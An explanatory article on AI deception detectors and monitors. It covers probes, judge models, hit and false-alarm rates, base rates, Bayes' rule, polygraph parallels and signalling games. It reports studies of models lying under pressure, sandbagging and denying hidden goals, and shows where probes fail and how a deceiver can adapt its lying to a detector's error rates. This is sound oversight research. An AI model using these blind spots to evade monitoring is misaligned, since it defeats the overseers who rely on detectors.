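# Trust in AI deception detectors and monitors that flag true and false outputs at different rates

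## What detectors flag, and the two rates that describe their errors

An AI deception detector is an automated check that examines an AI system's output, or the system's internal activity while producing it, and flags some outputs as suspect. Developers want such checks because language models do not always say what they otherwise treat as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests but still showed a substantial tendency to lie when a prompt put them under pressure. Detectors miss some false outputs and flag some true ones, usually at different rates.

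Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about a company's accounts, and a detector flags two of the answers. Either flagged answer may be true, and any of the other eight may be false. How far the user should change their mind about an answer depends on how often the detector flags false answers, how often it flags true ones, and how common false answers are.

### How the detectors work

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides detection methods into those that work from a system's behaviour and those that work from its internal states. The simplest behavioural method uses a second language model as a judge. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro read each conversation, including the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. They removed the system prompt (the operator's standing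 instructions) so that the judge could not simply read an order to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) expect that future models may no longer reason in a form that a judge can usefully check, so in *Telling FIBS* they tested judges that read an AI agent's actions without its reasoning.

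An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer for every word it reads or writes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train one. Researchers give the model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave the end of the sentence out of the training data, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" without "largest" or "smallest" and can learn only from the effect of the instruction. To score a new answer, they average the probe's output over the answer's words. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

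Another method is to ask the model a follow-up question. The crudest version asks "Did you lie?" and accepts the answer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* and found that models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. They suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. Cooney and colleagues ask whether the model lied and then run a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no", which may contain a trace of the lie even when the model denies it.

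Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asked the model questions unrelated to the suspect answer. In the version that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt, researchers ask 50 of these yes-or-no questions and record, for each one, the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word) of "yes" minus that of "no". A classifier then checks the 50 numbers for a pattern that tends to follow a lie.

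All these methods produce a score. Someone has to choose a threshold, and outputs that score at or above it are flagged. A detector that runs continuously on a deployed system and reports to an overseer is a monitor.

### False outputs, lies and strategic deception

People who talk about catching an AI in a deception may mean any of three things. A false output does not fit the facts, whatever the reason. A lie is a statement that its maker believes is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The literature often confuses these categories. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) warns that many papers use "lying" to describe hallucination, which is a model's fluent invention of facts.

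False outputs, lies and deception overlap but are not the same. Most false outputs may well be honest errors. A lie can also happen to be true. If a model wrongly believes a meeting is on Tuesday and says Wednesday to mislead the user, it has lied even though the meeting is on Wednesday. *Telling FIBS* allows for this by defining its target as any statement the model believes to be false. An actor on stage knowingly says false things without deceiving anyone. A careful selection of true statements can deceive very well, but no lie detector will catch it because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, lie detectors score only assertions.

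The definitions differ most on intent. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the bluff is strategic. They argue that a language model that has learned in training to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice looks more like the opossum, and that a detector that works on such a model might fail on one that plans. Chen and colleagues don't require intent. They call an output deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief inconsistent with the system's own, and the receiver's reasonable response to that belief benefits the system or could do so. Even a habit can therefore count as deception.

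Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which researchers have to infer. Hopkins and colleagues ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure and look for a contradiction. *Telling FIBS* also accepts clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a tool the model has just used, and beliefs the model must have absorbed to do well in training. Such labels are hard to get right, but they are needed to separate lies from honest statements that read the same. In one experiment in *Telling FIBS*, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them had it, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. A judge that saw only the text could not have told the denials apart. A probe on the activations flagged 94 percent of the lying denials and 3 percent of the honest ones.

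### The two error rates

Take 100 answers, 20 of them false, and a detector that scores each from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| Detector's score | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 to 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 64 |
| All | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 8, the detector flags 20 of the 100 answers, the same share as with the company's accounts. The hit rate is the share of false answers that it flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5 percent. The share of flags that are right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are false, here 20 percent. In this table, 16 of the 20 flagged answers are false, and so are 4 of the 80 unflagged ones. A different base rate would change both shares. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm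 rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Here it is 16, which means the detector is 16 times as likely to flag a false answer as a true one.

The base rate of deception in the laboratory is a poor guide to the base rate in use. *Telling FIBS* notes that models rarely deceive spontaneously, but exactly half of its training set consists of knowing falsehoods, by design.

If the threshold is lowered to 5, the detector catches 19 of the 20 false answers, a hit rate of 95 percent, but it also flags 16 of the 80 true ones, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent. Raising the threshold brings both rates down again. Both rates are 100 percent when the threshold is so low that the detector flags everything, and zero when it is so high that the detector flags nothing. Adjusting the threshold can only trade missed false answers for false alarms, or the reverse, so reducing both at once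 requires a better detector.

Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that performs at chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The table's detector has an AUROC of 0.93 if the scores within each row count as ties. The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but it doesn't give the hit rate or the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, and a user who receives a flag needs both.

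The false-alarm rate that comes with a given hit rate varies a good deal. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to reach chosen hit rates between 60 and 99 percent. At a hit rate of 90 percent, probes trained on the same kind of conversation they later checked raised false alarms on fewer than 3 percent of truthful answers in all but the smallest models. When the researchers trained probes on a different dataset, the false-alarm rate at the same hit rate rose above 30 percent for one family of models.

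Small choices in setting the threshold can also change the hit rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a hit rate of at least 96 percent for a probe at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues re-ran the probe. The released code had set the threshold from the pooled scores of single words, although the described method used the average score of each answer. Correcting this lowered the hit rate on one dataset from 96 to 73.2 percent.

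The rates also depend on the target, so an advertised hit rate means little unless the advertiser says what the detector is meant to catch. Suppose that five of the 20 false answers in the table are lies, that none of the true answers is, and that the detector, with its threshold back at 8, flags three of the five. Its hit rate is 80 percent for false answers but 60 percent for lies. Its false-alarm rate for lies is about 18 percent, because its other 17 flags fall on the 95 answers that are not lies. If two of the lies are part of a plan to mislead the user and the detector flags one of them, its hit rate for strategic deception is 50 percent and its false-alarm rate is about 19 percent.

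Even among lies, one detector can do very well on one kind and fail on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on the activations of a single model and tried them on four kinds of lie. This is how a simple linear probe, reading a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, performed with its threshold fixed throughout:

- When the model had instructions to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it was human, the probe flagged 99 percent of the lies, with an AUROC of 0.84.
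- When the model denied knowing the user's gender, which it had learnt in training and had instructions to keep secret, the hit rate was 10 percent and the AUROC 0.56.
- When it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, the hit rate was 76 percent and the AUROC 0.31.
- When it denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the probe caught practically none of the lies, and the AUROC was 0.13.

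In the third result, the detector had a hit rate of 76 percent, but its AUROC was well below 0.5, which means that honest answers tended to score higher than lies. Without the false-alarm rate, readers can't tell from a hit rate whether a detector is worse than chance.

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar spread with a different model. Their standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on lies told under instruction, 0.518 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure about well-known facts. They also note that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play, which are false alarms if the goal is to find strategic deception. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do about kinds of deception that nobody thought of.

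### Who receives a flag

The sender produces a statement, and the receiver must decide whether to believe it. Receivers can respond to a detector through compliance, which is acting on a flag, and reliance, which is taking less care because there is no flag. The two are easy to confuse, but a receiver can do a lot of one and little of the other. The user with the ten answers complies by checking the third and seventh against the accounts, and relies on the detector by leaving the other eight unchecked.

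An end user who sees a flag can do little more than look the matter up, ask again, discard the answer or ignore the flag. A human overseer can also read the full record, stop an agent or send the case to a colleague, but has more flags to handle. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes score an agent after every tool use, so one long task can produce many false alarms. On the longest tasks, the researchers had to stop using a general follow-up question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, because it produced too many false alarms. They replaced it with a narrower question about a hidden side task. Hopkins and colleagues add that detection helps only where operators can correct what it finds.

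Sometimes the receiver is an automated pipeline. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues study one that prepares training data. It sends flagged answers to an expensive evaluator, who usually prefers the truth, and unflagged ones to a cheap evaluator, who is easy to fool. In their simulation, the evaluator prefers a lie to the truthful answer about 73 percent of the time when the detector misses the lie, and about 12 percent of the time when the detector flags it. Compliance and reliance are both fixed rules here, which no one reconsiders case by case. A cheaper variant drops the expensive evaluator and penalises whatever the detector flags, so each false alarm penalises a true answer in training.

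Researchers disagree about how receivers should interpret flags, and four views are common. The first is that a flag is evidence, and a receiver can calculate its weight from the two error rates and the base rate. The second focuses on the sender, which may change what it says in response to being monitored by a detector. The third is that receivers misread detectors, giving their results more weight than the error rates warrant (over-trust) or less (under-use). The fourth is that nobody yet knows the error rates of current AI deception detectors well enough to use them.

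## The view that a flag is evidence to be weighed by its error rates

On the view that a flag is evidence, a detector is useful whenever it flags false outputs and true ones at different rates and the receiver knows both rates, even if the detector is wrong most of the time. The receiver adjusts the base rate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule works the same way for a probe, a judge model or a polygraph, and the receiver doesn't need to know how the detector works or why models lie.

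### Bayes' rule for a flag and for no flag

Write p for the base rate, β for the hit rate and α for the false-alarm rate. Out of N outputs, pN are false, and the detector flags βpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are true, and the detector flags α(1 − p)N of those. Among the flagged outputs, the ratio of false to true is therefore

βp / α(1 − p) = p/(1 − p) × β/α

If a fraction p of N outputs are false, the odds of falsehood before the check are p/(1 − p), the number of false outputs for each true one. When a detector flags a fraction β of the false outputs and a fraction α of the true ones, a flag multiplies those odds by β/α, the likelihood ratio. The detector leaves (1 − β)pN false outputs and (1 − α)(1 − p)N true ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/(1 − α). In either case, the new probability of falsehood is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

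For example, a detector might check 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are false, and flag 80 percent of the false outputs and 10 percent of the true ones.

| | False | True | All | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before the check, the odds that an output is false are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies these odds by 8, which gives 8 to 9, or a probability of 47 percent. The absence of a flag multiplies the original odds by 0.2/0.9, or two-ninths, which gives 2 to 81, or a probability of 2.4 percent. More than half of the flags are wrong, yet a flagged output is nearly 20 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one.

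If the two rates are equal, both factors are 1 and the detector is useless, however high its hit rate. A detector that flags 90 percent of lies and 90 percent of truths does no better than flagging outputs at random.

If a detector never flags a true output, its false-alarm rate α is zero and every flagged output is false. An unflagged output may still be false. If the detector catches 30 percent of false outputs, for example, the absence of a flag only multiplies the odds that an output is false by 0.7. If a detector instead catches every false output, an unflagged output is certainly true, but a flag may be only weak evidence that an output is false. Real detectors only approach these extremes, and a test with no false alarms on 100 true outputs does not show that the false-alarm rate is zero.

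A detector may also flag truths more often than lies. If its hit rate is 10 percent and its false-alarm rate is 40 percent, a flag divides the odds of falsehood by four, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 1.5. A receiver who knows these rates can still use the detector by treating a flag as evidence of truth. However, the probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested tended to score honest answers above lies for two of their four kinds of lie, and lies above honest answers for the other two. A receiver would have to know which kind of lie to expect before knowing whether a flag is evidence of truth or falsehood.

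### When falsehood is rare

Suppose now that one output in 10,000 is deceptive, and that the detector is much better, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 1 percent of the 999,900 honest ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9 percent, are right.

The flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the probability of deception almost ninetyfold, but only from 0.01 percent. If one output in ten were deceptive, the same detector's flags would be right ten times in eleven. The developers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 11,000 honest outputs, while still catching as many deceptive ones, for half of the flags to be right at a base rate of one in 10,000.

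The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for human liars. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and several US agencies use it to screen their staff. The Council compared two thresholds for a hypothetical test used to screen 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It gave the test an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered better than polygraphs achieve in the field.

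| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for each spy they found. At the strict threshold, a failed test is ten times as strong as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 51 instead of 5, but the test misses eight of the ten spies.

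The National Research Council compared these employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. With the same test, 83 percent of the suspects who failed would be guilty at the sensitive threshold and 98 percent at the strict one. The Council concluded that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or its threshold. The number of false alarms for each correct flag is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. The exact figures depend on a simplifying assumption about how scores are distributed, and the Council warned against taking them literally. But it expected the orders of magnitude to hold and the conclusions to apply to any test of similar accuracy.

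The table's last column shows that passing may be only weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy before the test, and passing at the strict threshold lowers that to 0.08 percent. Yet after talking to polygraph and counterintelligence officials in several agencies, the Council believed that many of them regarded anyone who passed as cleared.

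The Council also pointed out that nobody who screens a population knows the base rate exactly. The odds form of Bayes' rule keeps the detector's contribution separate from the base rate, so a developer can publish the two likelihood ratios and each receiver can apply them to their own estimate or range. If an overseer thinks that between one output in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is deceptive, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the probability of deception to between about 0.9 and 8 percent. That range is wide, but even its upper end is too low to treat the flag as proof.

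### What a hit rate leaves out

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Google's gemini-1.5-flash judge whether people in recordings were lying or telling the truth. They ran 12 experiments with more than 19,000 simulated judges. In one experiment, the model was right about 85.8 percent of the lies and 19.5 percent of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a news article from Markowitz's university.

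A company could advertise that judge as catching 86 percent of lies. But the judge is right about only 19.5 percent of truths, so its false-alarm rate is 80.5 percent and the likelihood ratio of its flag is 0.858/0.805, or about 1.07. After a flag, a receiver who had thought a statement equally likely to be true or false should put the chance of a lie at about 52 percent. A device that ignored the recordings and flagged 85.8 percent of them at random would have the same hit rate and leave the receiver at 50 percent.

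This judge flags most statements, true or false, and the absence of a flag is slightly stronger evidence than a flag. It did not flag 14.2 percent of the lies and 19.5 percent of the truths, a ratio of 0.73, so the absence of a flag lowers a 50 percent chance of a lie to 42 percent.

A detector can catch more lies simply by judging more statements false. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four language models judge 700 written statements and transcripts from people, about half of them lies. The models applied each of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs they received only a summary of the theory, and in the other half they also received relevant passages from its literature. Over 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 percent of the time, and the extra passages made no significant difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed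 accuracy only modestly, from 50.9 to 58.8 percent, but greatly changed how often the models judged statements true. They judged 88.1 percent true under truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty, but only 32.2 percent under the verifiability approach, which involves looking for details that someone could check.

Suppose that accuracy stayed at 54.6 percent throughout such a shift and that exactly half of the statements were lies. A judge that believes 88.1 percent of statements would then have a hit rate of about 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent. One that believes 32.2 percent would have a hit rate of about 72 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 63 percent. Comparing the judges by hit rate would favor the second, whose rate is more than four times the first's. But the second judge's flags are weaker evidence of a lie, with a likelihood ratio of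 1.15 compared with 2.3 for the first.

### How accuracy depends on the base rate

Quoting overall accuracy instead of a hit rate does not solve the problem. In human lie detection, the standard account of why comes from Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, who published their model in 2001. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the formula: accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. In the notation used here, that is

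accuracy = (1 − α)(1 − p) + βp

If accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay fixed, overall accuracy changes linearly with the base rate of lies. People usually have a truth bias, so they do better on truths than on lies, and their overall accuracy rises as lies become rarer. Suppose a judge is right about 65 percent of truths and 43 percent of lies. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 54 percent of the time, which is close to the average that Levine reports from research on human judges. With nine truths to every lie, accuracy rises to 63 percent, even though the judge is no better at telling truths from lies.

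For an AI judge that flags most statements as lies, accuracy instead rises with the share of lies. With a hit rate of 85.8 percent and a false-alarm rate of 80.5 percent, accuracy would be 26 percent if one statement in ten was a lie, 53 percent if half were, and 79 percent if nine in ten were. The likelihood ratio of its flag would be 1.07 in all three cases.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes the use of equal numbers of truths and lies as ubiquitous in laboratory studies of lie detection. The studies' accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to settings where most people are honest. Markowitz and Levine also tested a more lifelike mix of truths and lies, which they called an ecological base rate, on some interviews that people judge with more than 70 percent accuracy. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reprints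 their abstract, which gives the model's accuracy there as 15.9 percent. If the model's two accuracy rates were 85.8 and 19.5 percent, the change in base rate cannot fully explain this result, because no weighted average of those rates is below 19.5. Unless the rest of the difference is due to chance, the model must also have been less accurate on those interviews.

When falsehood is very rare, high accuracy is easy to achieve and is almost no evidence that a detector works. In the Council's example, the strict threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing every employee without a test would be correct 99.9 percent of the time.

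The Park–Levine model has experimental support. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014). Accuracy followed the predicted line in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. A rival account, interpersonal deception theory, holds that people are sensitive to whether others are telling the truth. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to its proponent Judee Burgoon, defends the Park–Levine view that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception, including in live conversation.

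The dispute bears on whether a receiver can measure error rates at one base rate and use them at another. The straight lines suggest that human judges' error rates are fairly stable as the mix of true and false statements changes. A probe with a fixed threshold should be more stable, since it scores each output regardless of how many others are false. But its error rates will shift if the kinds of lies in the field differ from those in the laboratory.

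### When a flag should change an action

A flag can change what a receiver believes without changing what the receiver should do. Let q be the probability that an output is false once the receiver has seen the detector's result. If accepting a falsehood costs A, then accepting the output has an expected cost of qA. If rejecting a truth costs R, then rejecting the output has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Rejecting is cheaper when

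q/(1 − q) > R/A

or equivalently when q is greater than R/(R + A). If accepting a falsehood costs four times as much as rejecting a truth, the cut-off is 1/5, and the receiver should reject anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being false.

Go back to the 1,000 outputs, where a flag means a 47 percent chance of falsehood and no flag means 2.4 percent. What the receiver should do depends on how the costs compare:

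- If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off is 50 percent, and the receiver should accept even the flagged outputs.
- If accepting a falsehood costs four times as much, the receiver would accept everything without a detector, and should now reject what it flags.
- At 20 times the cost, the cut-off is just under 5 percent. Without a detector the receiver would reject everything, so here it is the absence of a flag that changes the action, by making 830 outputs acceptable.
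- At 100 times the cost, the cut-off is about 1 percent, and the receiver should reject even the unflagged outputs.

A receiver rarely needs to know exactly how bad each kind of error is. In this example, rejecting flagged outputs and accepting the rest is the best policy whenever accepting a falsehood is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as rejecting a truth.

The same rule helps in choosing a threshold. In the earlier table of 100 answers, a score of 8 to 10 had a likelihood ratio of 16. A score of 5 to 7 occurred on 15 percent of both the false and the true answers, so it left the chance of falsehood at the base rate of 20 percent. Whether to flag those answers depends only on how harmful each kind of error is. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold should stay at 8. If accepting a false answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the cut-off for the chance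 of falsehood falls to 9 percent and the threshold should drop to 5. A receiver who sees the score can make this choice for each answer, but one who sees only a flag at the lower threshold cannot tell a 9 from a 6.

The cost rule also supports perhaps the best argument for the whole view. Suppose again that accepting a falsehood is four times as bad as rejecting a truth, and count rejecting one truth as a loss of 1. Accepting all 1,000 outputs gives a loss of 400, because 100 of them are false. Rejecting them all gives a loss of 900. Rejecting only what the detector flags gives a loss of 170, with 90 from false alarms and 80 from the 20 missed falsehoods. A receiver who knows the rates will follow a detector only where doing so lowers the expected loss, so a free detector can never make such a receiver worse off on average, however bad it is. The argument assumes that the rates are known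 and that senders do not change what they say because of the detector, and critics dispute both assumptions.

Most receivers can also check an output before deciding, so a detector can be well worth running even when more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong. Suppose one output in 10,000 is deceptive and the detector has a likelihood ratio of 90. An overseer who investigates every flag will find one deception for every 112 investigations, compared with one for every 10,000 if they picked outputs at random. If an investigation costs a dollar and always establishes whether the output is deceptive, investigating every flag is worthwhile as long as catching a deception is worth more than $112.

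The Council reached a similar view of the polygraph. It advised that, if agencies used the test for screening at all, a failure should only trigger a detailed investigation and never justify action against an employee by itself. Doctors screen for rare diseases this way, but they usually have a more accurate second test, and the Council knew of none for the polygraph. Some AI outputs also have a better second test, such as checking a figure against a company's accounts, but there may be none for a model's reports about its own aims.

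The harm that errors cause is often harder to estimate than their rates. The Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis of polygraph screening because the evidence was weak and people disagreed about how to compare things like staff morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It also counted harms that the simple rule leaves out, such as good applicants who stay away for fear of a false alarm. These are good reasons to distrust a precise cut-off, but they don't justify ignoring harms when setting a threshold, since any threshold trades one error against the other, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately.

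### Detectors that share errors

A receiver with two detectors can correctly multiply their likelihood ratios only if the detectors err independently. This means that among true outputs, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same holds for hits among false outputs.

In a set of one million outputs, 100 of them deceptive, a detector with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent will flag 90 deceptive outputs and 9,999 honest ones. If a second detector has the same rates and errs independently, it will flag 81 of those 90 and about 100 of those 9,999. An output flagged by both then has a 45 percent chance of being deceptive, compared with 0.9 percent after one flag.

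Now suppose that both detectors tend to mistake fiction for deception, as Natarajan and colleagues found one common type of probe does. The second detector still flags 1 percent of all honest outputs, but it flags half of the honest outputs that the first one flagged. The outputs flagged by both detectors now include 81 deceptive ones and about 5,000 honest ones, so an output with both flags has only a 1.6 percent chance of being deceptive. The second flag multiplies the odds of deception by 1.8 instead of 90. If the second detector were an exact copy of the first, its flag would add nothing. The National Research Council says more generally that any dependence between tests reduces the new information each one provides.

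The accuracy of a pair of detectors also depends on how an overseer combines them. Two detectors with independent errors, each with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, have a combined hit rate of 81 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent if both must flag an output. If a flag from either is enough, the rates are 99 percent and about 2 percent. Shared errors weaken both policies because the detectors then tend to miss the same lies and raise the same false alarms.

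Error rates published separately for each detector do not show how often two detectors make the same errors. To measure this, a developer has to run both on the same outputs and count the shared errors. Two probes trained on the same data probably share many errors, and repeated flags from one monitor over a single long task may also be wrong together. A judge that reads the text and a probe that reads activations are more likely to err on different outputs, though both could still misjudge the same piece of fiction.

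Agreement between detectors can even be a bad sign. According to the Council, polygraph examiners who saw their colleagues' results before scoring a chart would agree more often, but the final decision would probably be less accurate. An overseer who shows a judge model another model's verdict before asking for its own should expect the same problem.

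## The view that senders adapt: signalling games with a detector

The calculations so far used a fixed base rate. A sender who knows the detector's error rates may lie more or less often because of them, which changes the share of flags that are correct even if the detector stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, one in ten was false and 47 percent of the flags were correct. If the sender grows cautious and only one output in 100 is false, that share drops to 7 percent. If the sender notices that receivers trust unflagged outputs, and three outputs in ten are false, the share rises to 77 percent, and the chance that an unflagged output is false rises from 2.4 to 8.7 percent.

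A receiver can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a message is to be false, given whether it was flagged, but only if the receiver knows how often the sender lies. How often the sender lies depends on how the sender expects the receiver to respond to flags, and that response depends on how often the receiver thinks the sender lies. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's.

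### Signalling games and their equilibria

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe the standard framework, a signalling game. The sender knows a fact, called the sender's type, that the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and acts. The outcome for each player depends on the sender's type and the receiver's action.

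An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the receiver must also use Bayes' rule to infer the sender's type from each message, given how often each type sends it. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to a message that no type sends in equilibrium, so if one arrives, the receiver may believe anything about the sender's type. Several results below depend on this freedom.

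In a separating equilibrium, each type of sender sends its own message, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message and the receiver learns nothing from it. In mixed cases, a message shifts the receiver's belief without settling it. How much the receiver learns depends largely on how closely the players' interests align. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, show that when senders commit to a policy in advance, fully shared interests lead to full disclosure and fully opposed interests lead to none.

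### Adding a detector

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, added a detector to a game between opponents. In their main example the deceiver is the one most readers will side with. A company defends its network with honeypots, which are decoy computers that exist only to attract intruders. The defender is the sender and an attacker is the receiver. The game runs as follows:

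1. Chance decides whether a system is real or a decoy. The defender knows which it is, and the attacker knows only the share of decoys.
2. The defender makes the system look busy, as real systems usually do, or idle, as decoys usually do. A busy-looking decoy and an idle-looking real system are lies.
3. The attacker tests for faked activity, such as mouse movements that are too regular. The test raises an alarm with probability β if the appearance is false and α if it is true.
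4. The attacker combines the share of decoys, the appearance and the alarm into a belief about the system.
5. The attacker attacks or withdraws.

The attacker wants to attack real systems and leave decoys alone, and the defender wants the attacker to do the reverse. Faking an appearance carries no penalty, and appearances matter to both players only through what the attacker does. Both players know β and α, but neither can change them. Zhang and colleagues describe the detector as a second move by chance.

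With these payoffs there is no separating equilibrium, because if appearances always revealed the type, the attacker would act on them and the defender would do better by swapping the appearances.

### Five regimes

The outcome depends on the share of decoys and on which of the detector's errors is more common. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if β is above 1 − α, which means that it flags truths at a higher rate than it misses lies, and conservative if β is below 1 − α. The table compares two detectors. The aggressive one, taken from their paper, has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. The conservative one has the miss and false-alarm rates swapped, which gives a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The comparison assumes that attacking a decoy and sparing a real system are equally bad for the attacker.

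| Share of decoys | What the attacker does | Appearances, aggressive detector | Appearances, conservative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5% | Attacks everything | All busy or all idle | All busy or all idle |
| 12.5–25% | Attacks everything | All busy | All idle |
| 25–75% | Uses the alarm | 75% true | 25% true |
| 75–87.5% | Attacks nothing | All idle | All busy |
| Over 87.5% | Attacks nothing | All idle or all busy | All idle or all busy |

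In the four outer regimes, the attacker ignores both the appearance and the alarm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems are decoys and that all 1,000 look busy. The aggressive detector raises an alarm on 45 decoys and 285 real systems. An alarm makes it more likely that a system is a decoy, but decoys are so rare that the system is still probably real, so the attacker goes ahead.

With 200 decoys among 1,000 systems, the defender has to choose the right uniform appearance. If all the systems look busy, the aggressive detector raises an alarm on 180 decoys and 240 real systems, and the attacker still ignores it. If they all look idle, the detector raises no alarm on 140 decoys and 80 real systems, so the attacker would start to trust an idle appearance without an alarm. Pawlick and colleagues prove that once the attacker's action depends on the alarm, the defender gains by changing the appearance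 of either the real systems or the decoys, so a uniform appearance is no longer stable. The defender can therefore sustain only the busy appearance, which is true of 80 percent of the systems. With the conservative detector, the result is reversed. The defender makes everything look idle, and 80 percent of appearances are false.

In the middle regime, giving every system the same appearance is not stable. For example, with 400 systems, half of them decoys, and the aggressive detector, the defender in equilibrium gives 300 systems a true appearance and 100 a false one. The detector raises an alarm on 90 of the true appearances and 90 of the false ones, so after an alarm the attacker faces even odds that the appearance is true. Of the appearances that raise no alarm, 210 are true and 10 are false.

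The sender, here the defender, has settled on telling one lie for every three truths. An alarm from this detector triples the odds of a lie, so after an alarm a lie and a truth are equally likely. If the defender lied less often, the attacker would ignore alarms, and lying would become safe. If the defender lied more often, the attacker would disbelieve every appearance that set off an alarm, and the defender would do better by telling the truth and letting false alarms mislead the attacker. The attacker disbelieves five in six of the appearances that set off an alarm, so that lying and telling the truth work equally well for the defender, each fooling the attacker 25 percent of the time.

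The conservative detector reverses the pattern. Of the 400 appearances, 300 are false and 100 are true. An alarm sounds for 210 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, and the attacker always disbelieves those. The remaining 90 false and 90 true appearances leave the attacker at even odds when no alarm sounds. The attacker trusts five in six of them and is again right 75 percent of the time overall.

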